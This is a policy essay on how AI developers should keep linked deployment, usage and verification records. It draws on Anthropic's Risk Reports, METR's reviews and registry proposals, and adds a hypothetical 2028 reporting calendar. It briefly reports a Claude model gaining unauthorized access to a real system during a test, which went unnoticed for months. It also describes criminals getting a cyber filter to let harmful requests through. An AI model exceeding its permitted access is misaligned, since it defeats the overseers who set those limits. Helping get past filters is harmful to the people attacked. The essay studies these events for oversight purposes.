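Anthropic splits its publications more than other developers do. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a system card with each new model and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each Risk Report covers all models that were public on a stated date, no more than 30 days before publication, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The company must also describe noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the last report and review its decisions to use new models internally. The first report, in February 2026, listed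 every Claude model by release date, which is a rudimentary deployment record.

Between reports, if Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analyzed, the policy requires it to publish an analysis of that model within 30 days. It must do the same when it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an early example of a report on one model, came out on 7 April, the day the company announced the model.

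Anthropic reports misuse in a separate, less regular series. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) appeared in September, after three threat reports in 2025, and covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, criminals stole a business's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The overview names only model families, such as Haiku and Opus, so readers can't match a case to a particular system card or learn which safeguards were active at the time.

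OpenAI and Google also publish separate misuse reports, but a series of public risk reports covering all a company's models seems to have been Anthropic's idea. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research group, hoped that other companies would adopt the practice. The nearest equivalents at OpenAI and Google are the Model Report updates they send to the AI Office. GovAI also noted that Risk Reports still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

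METR's reviews of the February Risk Report's section on the risk that AI speeds up AI research are the best template for a verification entry, because they tell readers which text METR checked and what evidence it saw. METR (2026) published two reviews in May. One covers the report as METR first received it, and the other covers changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version. METR recommends the first review to readers and promised another if the final changes affected its opinion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists its evidence, which included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

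Anthropic's policy requires such a review only when a report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the report's redactions stop outsiders from judging its conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a review. It did not request one for the August report, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### What connects the records

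The deployment, usage and verification records need a shared version identifier, consistent dates and a log of claims so that readers can match their entries. Three separate records that nobody could match would be worse than one muddled document.

The identifier should cover the whole deployed product, including the weights, system prompt, filters and tools. If the developer replaces the filter in version D1, the product becomes D2, even though the weights are the same. The servers should store this identifier with every request, so that investigators can later tell which version a criminal used. A content hash for each part would let an inspector check that the identifier is accurate.

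Each entry also needs the date of the event, the date the developer learned of it, and the date of publication. These can be months apart, as Anthropic's summer of 2026 shows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | A Claude model gains unauthorized access to a real system during a test; nobody notices |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its test transcripts |
| 24 July | The system card for Claude Opus 5 cites an earlier finding that Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk" |
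| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| 14 August | The Risk Report raises the company's estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" |
| 1 September | The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers readers to the August report |

The April and 23 July dates come from a letter that Rep. Casar's office published, in which members of Congress summarized Anthropic's answers and asked for a complete timeline. Anthropic's July card was probably an honest account of what the company believed that day, but a customer who read only that card would have had an outdated rating within three weeks. Anthropic linked its September card back to the Risk Report, which is good practice, but the July card also needed a link forward to the updated rating.

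A developer could keep a log that gives each important public claim a number and records its exact words, the version tested and the claim's current status: unchecked, confirmed, in doubt, contradicted or superseded. The log must also name the edition of the safety framework behind each claim. Anthropic (2026) put four editions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 26 May, and a fifth on 8 July. The May edition changed the threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons, so when a developer says a model is "below the threshold", readers need the date to know which threshold it means.

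### Who should receive what

A company that assigns its own identifiers can also reuse them or make it unclear which model they refer to. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a public authority that would prevent this. Developers would register a powerful model with their national government before releasing it, and the registry would give it a unique identifier. The entry would include the model's size, the data and computing used to train it, its security, and any evaluation results. Only approved officials could read these details, but anyone could check whether a model was registered, and businesses would have to do so before using a powerful model.

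The proposal groups versions into families to limit paperwork. GPT-3 consisted of eight models when OpenAI first described it, and at least fifty have since had that name. A developer would have to file a full new entry only if a version was, for example, 20% larger than the most capable one in its family, used 20% more computing or data, or showed a marked rise in a dangerous ability. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the new version's name. It would also confirm or correct its entries twice a year.

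This would work well for new models but badly for changes to safeguards. Switching off a biology filter doesn't change a model's size, data or computing, so the developer might have to report only a name, or nothing. A registry should therefore also record when a developer weakens a major safeguard. The proposal leaves incident reports to other bodies, which is consistent with keeping a separate usage record.

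*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing information by recipient. Only governments would receive details of how developers train and deploy their models, including future training runs and usage statistics. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive information on risks, incidents and safeguards. A developer would receive its competitors' reports only if it contributed its own, and the copies sent to competitors could omit the reporting company's name.

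Events in 2026 support sharing information about incidents between developers. According to the letter from Casar's office, Anthropic began searching its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and then found break-ins that it had missed for up to three months. Under the state laws, developers report incidents to officials, who don't have to tell other companies what they learned.

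The two proposals keep more information secret than a deployment record requires. Customers should see version names, dates and a general description of each change, while training plans can be visible only to the government. Neither proposal has a separate category for verification. Kolt and colleagues mention approved auditors mainly as a way to catch false reports, and note that some information counts as both a description of the model and a safeguard. Developers will have the same difficulty sorting entries into separate deployment, usage and verification records.

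### A calendar for 2028

A hypothetical developer with more than $500 million in revenue has signed the EU Code. It releases a new model in the United States and Europe on the same day in 2028, when Illinois's audit requirement will be in effect. The calendar assumes Congress has not displaced the state laws.

| Date and event | What the developer or auditor writes | Where it goes, and by when | What stays out of the public copy |
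|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14 March: release of D1 | Deployment entry; transparency report; Model Report; training-data documents | Website and AI Office, both by 14 March | The filter's rules; the exact training mixture |
| Tuesday 16 May: a looser cyber filter turns D1 into D2 | Deployment entry; new transparency report; updated Model Report | Website by 16 May; AI Office by 19 May | The types of request that now get through |
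| Monday 12 June: discovery that criminals used the model to break into a hospital supplier | Usage entry; serious-incident report; later, a public threat report | AI Office by 17 June; the threat report is voluntary | Victims' names; the criminals' prompts; detection methods |
| Monday 18 September: the auditor reports a broken promise | Verification entry; audit report and summary | Website and Illinois officials by 18 October | Ways around the filter |

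In March, the developer reports that its cyber filter blocked 97 of 100 harmful test requests. Security professionals complain that the filter also blocks their legitimate work, so the developer loosens it in May, and the new version blocks 94 of 100. The developer's framework counts any weakening of a safeguard as a substantial modification, so the change requires a new transparency report. Under a looser framework, only the deployment entry would record the change.

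The company also decides that the change undermines its case to the AI Office, so it completes a full assessment and approves the updated Model Report on Friday 12 May. It must give the AI Office a copy within five business days.

The June break-in probably isn't a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because people directed the attack, nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Under the EU Code, it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the company reports it to the AI Office and considers whether its Model Report needs another update. Kodama and Chen note that signatories must keep incident documentation for at least five years, so the company can't overwrite this entry when it closes the case.

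Investigators then use the version identifier to separate the requests sent to D1 from those sent to D2. The criminals sent 200 harmful requests to D1, of which 6 (3%) got through, and 450 to D2, of which 81 (18%) got through. The May test had suggested about 6%. Some of the increase may have come from the criminals learning what worked. Without the identifier, the company would have seen only that 87 of 650 requests (13%) got through, and it might never have connected the attack with the looser filter.

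In September, the auditor compares two dates. The framework requires the chief safety officer to approve any weaker safeguard before it goes live. The deployment record shows that the new filter went live on 16 May, while the approval is dated 18 May. By October, the log of claims contains these entries:

| Claim | Version tested | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks 97 of 100 harmful requests | D1 | Superseded on 16 May |
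| The filter blocks 94 of 100 harmful requests | D2 | In doubt since June |
| We followed our framework when we changed the filter | D2 | Contradicted on 18 September |
| The model gives novices little help with biological weapons | D1 | Unchecked by outsiders |

The last line may matter most to readers because it shows that, after six months and an audit, nobody outside the company has tested one of its most important claims.

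### Where the design could fail

A later update can't undo a failure to report something that was due at release. If the developer left the model's intended uses out of the March report and added them in April, it would have been breaking California's rule until then. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have given companies 30 days to correct a violation. California's penalty clause has no such period, though a prompt correction might reduce the fine. Regular updates could encourage late reporting if staff came to treat the release report as a first draft, but the dates in the records would at least show what was late.

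Some events could be left out of all three records. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had 133 million chats with its models over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A lapse like this involves no new model, and it need not involve misuse or an outside check, so each team could assume that another would log it. To help prevent this, the deployment record should include anything that changes what a group of users can get from a model, even by accident, and the usage record should include any harm to outsiders, even during a test. One named person should decide where to record the remaining cases.

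A developer could also point readers to its most flattering record. In the 2028 example, it could advertise the filter's 94% score and leave the criminals' success rate in a threat report that few customers read. It could also cite an approving outside review of one section as if the review covered everything. The developer should therefore publish a single index that shows the latest entry in each record and every claim that is in doubt or contradicted. The index should also state how many claims outsiders have checked, because "three of 40" is more informative than "independently verified".

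Staff can help catch selective reporting if they see the full records. Anthropic's policy promises unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to all staff with ordinary clearance. As Kodama and Chen explain, California protects any employee in the state who reports reasonable evidence that a company has broken SB 53, including by violating its own framework.

Small teams would have more paperwork. McKernon and colleagues rejected quarterly registry updates because they would put constant administrative pressure on laboratories, and Kolt and colleagues warn that some developers may lack the staff to collect and report the information governments want. The full design makes sense only for developers that must already produce most of the documents. A frontier developer with $200 million in revenue has to report much less to the states, so one page with three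 headings and a list of versions would be enough.

### Compared with a single living document

A developer could keep correcting one report instead of issuing separate updates. Customers would then always find the latest text in the same place. System cards already work partly this way. Sixteen days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk in its summary from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. It logged the change, so readers could tell that the company had fixed an error rather than revised its judgment.

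A living document works less well when other people's findings depend on its wording. METR had to write two reviews because the report it had examined was about to change. If Anthropic had kept METR's opinion in a document it was still editing, the opinion could have ended up beside text METR had never read. A long changelog also mixes corrections with news, so a repaired link can sit next to a changed risk rating, and readers have to work out which entries matter.

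Some documents fit neither a release report nor a regular series. Anthropic published a separate assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents, including the full transcript of the incident that worried it most, so that others could build on its analysis. Most people who could use this material would have missed it in a system card of several hundred pages.

The most practical arrangement for a large developer is probably a continually updated index of dated documents that never change. Customers would start from the index, and an auditor could cite a document knowing its text would be the same a year later. A small developer could get most of this benefit from a single report that it updates, provided it kept a copy of every earlier edition.
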